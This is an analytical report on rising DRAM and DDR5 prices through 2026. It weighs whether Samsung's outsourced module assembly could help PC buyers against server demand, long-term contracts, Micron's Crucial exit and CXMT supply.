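At recent prices, Samsung seems to have less reason to make this switch than Koumpouras assumes. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost about $52 under contract in October, or $3.25 per gigabit, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) ("DRAM sets a record for the tenth month in a row"). TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If HBM needs three times as much silicon per gigabit as DDR5, it would have to sell for $9.75 per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. If better yields cut the ratio to two, it would still have to sell for $6.50.

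At these prices, Samsung therefore earns more from a wafer of DDR5 than from a wafer of HBM, even before counting the higher cost of packaging HBM. But it still has to deliver the HBM it has sold for 2027, and it could lose orders for later generations if it fails to supply a customer such as Nvidia. HBM prices may also be catching up, since TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise by 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter with HBM included, but by 10 to 15% without it.

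Server demand is probably the bigger threat to PC buyers, because servers use the same DDR5 chips. TrendForce warned in October that PC memory supply could fall in 2027 as memory makers shift more capacity to server products. The warning covered the whole industry and didn't mention Samsung's contractors, but a contractor's line can build server modules as well as PC modules.

Cloud companies also have far more money to spend than PC makers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share of that spending growing from 47% to 68% between those years. These figures imply that the companies will spend about 2.2 times as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026. Much of the increase comes from higher prices, but the companies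 are prepared to pay that much more.

### DDR5 prices since September 2025

Large buyers such as PC makers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with memory makers every month or quarter. The spot price is what sellers charge for immediate delivery. Shop prices tend to follow both after a delay, because shops first sell the stock they already have.

Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, the 60% increase that Fan and Kuo reported. Conventional DRAM prices then rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026.

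Price increases had become much smaller by summer. Suppliers were signalling rises of about 30% for the third quarter, according to Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026). TrendForce forecast 13 to 18%, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) ("Memory prices supported by AI servers in the third quarter, but rising more slowly"). TrendForce's estimate had not changed by October, so most buyers apparently didn't accept the full 30%.

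| Period | Contract price | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $149 | Samsung's 32 GB DDR5 module |
| November 2025 | $239 | Samsung's 32 GB DDR5 module |
| First quarter of 2026 | Up 90–95% | Conventional DRAM |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Up 13–18% | Conventional DRAM, estimate |
| October 2026 | $52 | One 16-gigabit DDR5 chip |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Up 10–15% | Conventional DRAM, forecast |
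| First quarter of 2027 | Up 5–10% | Conventional DRAM, forecast |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Up 3–8% | Conventional DRAM, forecast |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | Up 0–5% in each | Conventional DRAM, forecast |

A 32-gigabyte module needs sixteen 16-gigabit chips. At October's price, the chips alone would cost $832, more than five times what Samsung had charged for the whole module 13 months earlier. The comparison is rough because the module price is Samsung's own, while the chip price covers the wider market. But it fits a finding by Counterpoint, another research firm, that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Those figures imply an average price about 4.5 times that of a year earlier.

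TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Prices for PC makers would therefore rise more slowly but not return to 2025 levels.

Oddly, a larger memory kit cost more per gigabyte in shops than a smaller one. *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に* ("DDR5-6000 2×64 GB kits rise further to 550,000 yen"; 佐藤, 2026) surveyed shops in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district in early November. A pair of 64-gigabyte modules cost 550,000 yen, or about 4,300 yen per gigabyte. One pair of 16-gigabyte modules was still on sale for under 60,000 yen, or less than 1,900 yen per gigabyte.

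At an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, the chips in the smaller kit would have cost a manufacturer about 125,000 yen at October contract prices, more than twice the kit's retail price. The shop was probably selling modules made from cheaper chips bought months earlier. Only one model remained below 60,000 yen, so shoppers may soon have to pay much more, whatever happens to contract prices.

### Fewer PCs at higher prices

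PC sales fell sharply as memory became more expensive. IDC counted 62.7 million PCs in the third quarter, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, after a 3.8% decline in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a lower count of 57 million, down 21%. The totals may differ because research firms don't all count the same devices as PCs. IDC forecast an 11.3% decline for the full year.

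These figures exaggerate how much demand fell in the summer. Early in the year, PC makers and distributors stocked up on PCs before memory prices rose further. Distributors were still selling that stock in the third quarter, so they ordered fewer new machines. Jitesh Ubrani, a research director at IDC, said the unsold stock could lead to promotions, but he expected prices to stay well above those of a year earlier.

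At the prices above, the DRAM in a 16-gigabyte PC cost about $75 in September 2025 and $416 in October 2026. A PC maker that paid the full contract price would have to raise the PC's price by about $340, accept a lower profit or save money elsewhere. Some have fitted smaller SSDs in their mainstream models.

Shoppers hadn't yet felt the full increase in autumn. TrendForce expected laptops with more expensive memory to replace older stock in the fourth quarter and hurt sales, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* ("Memory price rises return, with DRAM and NAND both up in the fourth quarter"). Even if outsourcing immediately slowed the rise in contract prices, PC prices could keep rising for months as computers with memory bought after earlier increases reached shops.

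PC makers' demand for memory fell less than their sales because they kept buying DRAM aggressively, expecting supply to be tight in 2027. Their buying helped keep contract prices high.

### How Samsung divides its memory

Samsung makes two decisions that determine how much memory is available for PCs. When a wafer enters the fab, the company decides whether to make HBM, DDR5 or the low-power DRAM used in phones. These are different chip designs, so it can't turn phone memory into a PC module later. After a DDR5 chip is packaged, Samsung can still choose whether to put it in a PC module, put it in a server module or sell it to a company such as Kingston. The contractors' extra lines make it easier to switch between PC and server modules.

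PC makers had some protection in 2026. 蘇 reports that memory makers delivered the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module companies quarter by quarter. This arrangement predated reports of the outsourcing, so steady deliveries in late 2026 wouldn't show that the contractors had helped.

Memory makers had increased the share of smaller server modules at their customers' request, but still couldn't match the mix customers wanted. North American cloud companies ordered extra server modules even after they had finished negotiating multiyear supply agreements, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* ("DRAM revenue up 24.5% in the third quarter, Samsung stays first").

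Samsung's own phones have no guaranteed priority either. In late 2025 the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung's chip division had refused to give its phone division a supply agreement of more than a year. 蘇 reports that phone makers were still short of memory in October 2026 as suppliers moved capacity to servers. If the chip division won't favor Samsung's own phone division, it seems unlikely to reserve modules for PC makers that pay less than cloud companies.

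### What long-term agreements commit Samsung to

Samsung hasn't published the volumes or prices in its multi-year contracts with ten large customers. Citing TrendForce data, 박 reports that across the industry, price caps in long-term agreements apply to about half of the DRAM that customers buy, and that some agreements keep the price within a set range.

Under a hypothetical contract with a price range of $40 to $55 per chip, the customer still pays $55 if the market price rises to $60, and the memory maker still receives $40 if it falls to $30. When market prices exceed the cap, a supplier with many such contracts earns less than it would without them, which is why TrendForce expected some suppliers' server prices to rise more slowly than average. Server buyers therefore don't always pay more than PC makers for the same chip, but their contracts give them a stronger claim to it.

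These commitments can leave other customers with less memory even when production grows. Suppose a company makes 100 units of memory and has promised 50 to contract customers. The next year it makes 105 but has promised 70. Everyone else gets 35 units instead of 50, a cut of 30%.

Something similar may explain an industry forecast of shrinking DRAM supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in October that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. The forecast makes more sense if it describes what is left for customers without long-term contracts, such as smaller module brands, because a fall in total output would contradict Samsung's forecast of higher shipments and TrendForce's expectation that the industry would ship more DRAM in the fourth quarter. A month earlier, Han (2026),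 in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported that the growing number of long-term contracts would worsen the shortage in 2027.

Large PC makers can also sign long-term agreements, and several may have, since Samsung hasn't named its ten customers. Buyers of those brands would be better protected than people who build or upgrade their own PCs. For both groups, protection would depend more on the contracts than on where the modules are soldered.

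### Micron's withdrawal from Crucial

Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close its Crucial consumer business and stop supplying shops at the end of February 2026. It wanted the memory for larger customers in faster-growing markets. *Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents Samsung's plan as a step in the same direction.

Micron stopped selling consumer modules, while Samsung is paying contractors to assemble more modules, including some for PCs. Micron's decision is worse for someone who wants to upgrade a PC, because it removed a major brand from the shops. But it didn't reduce the number of chips Micron made, and PC makers could still buy them.

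Crucial's closure also weakens the case that PC buyers will benefit from Samsung's outsourcing. Micron already had the production lines to keep supplying Crucial, but it closed the business because it preferred to send its chips elsewhere. Samsung could do the same with modules assembled in India or Vietnam, even if its contractors can make many more of them.

### Chips from CXMT

Unlike assembly contractors, CXMT fabricates additional DRAM, which can help PC buyers. Chinese module brands such as KingBank and Gloway have sold DDR5 modules with chips thought to be CXMT's since late 2024. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that HP and Dell were testing CXMT's memory and that Acer and Asus were also considering Chinese suppliers.

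Buyers in other markets could benefit even if PC makers use CXMT memory only in some of their computers. If HP put it in laptops for Asia, it would need fewer Samsung chips there and could use them in laptops for Europe or the United States. A US law will limit this from December 2027, when it restricts federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT's chips. A PC maker with government customers will have to keep its CXMT chips separate from its other memory.

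TrendForce's figures for the third quarter also put a rough upper limit on CXMT's size. The market was worth $192.6 billion, of which Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 87%. Subtracting their revenue and that of the three Taiwanese makers 박 lists leaves about $19 billion, or 10% of the market. CXMT's share can't be larger than that if TrendForce's total includes it. Increasing CXMT's output by a fifth would add perhaps 2% to world supply, assuming its share of output is similar to its share of revenue. The extra supply would help, but data centres could easily absorb it.

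### Looking for an effect since September

The clearest change since the September reports is that contract prices are rising more slowly, but the slowdown began months earlier, before most of the contractors' new capacity was running.

Weak PC demand is a more likely cause. The price of ordinary PC memory rose for an eighth month in November, to another record, but the increase shrank because PCs were selling poorly, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) ("NAND price falls for the first time in 23 months, and DRAM rises more slowly"). In December, 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) ("DRAM at a record for ten months, Chinese companies hold off buying") reported that some Chinese manufacturers were putting off purchases because memory had become too expensive. TrendForce also cited the price caps in long-term agreements.

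Fears about AI spending set off the fall in spot prices in November. 이 (2026), in *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* ("DDR5 spot price down 1% amid talk of an AI peak"), reported that DRAM prices fell for two days in a row after the US midterm elections, as investors worried that companies would build fewer AI data centres. By mid-November, sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further falls, according to 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* ("DRAM and NAND spot prices weak, buyers wait and see"). Prices were weakest for DDR4, which the reported outsourcing of DDR5 modules would hardly affect.

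If a shortage of assembly capacity had been raising prices, finished modules should have cost much more than the chips on them. The Tokyo prices don't show this. The 64-gigabyte modules cost only about 10% more per gigabyte than October's contract price for chips, at the same assumed exchange rate, and the cheapest 16-gigabyte modules cost far less. One survey of shops can't settle the matter, especially when some of the shops are selling old stock. A better test would compare the prices that PC makers pay for modules and for loose chips before and after the contractors expand.

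None of the price changes since September can be traced to the outsourcing. But the server market gives some idea of where extra modules might go. On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue because some cloud companies had begun to order less server memory, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) ("TrendForce cuts its 2027 memory forecast, DRAM contract prices may level off in the second half"). TrendForce still expected the market to stay tight, because other cloud companies were quickly taking up the memory the first group no longer wanted.
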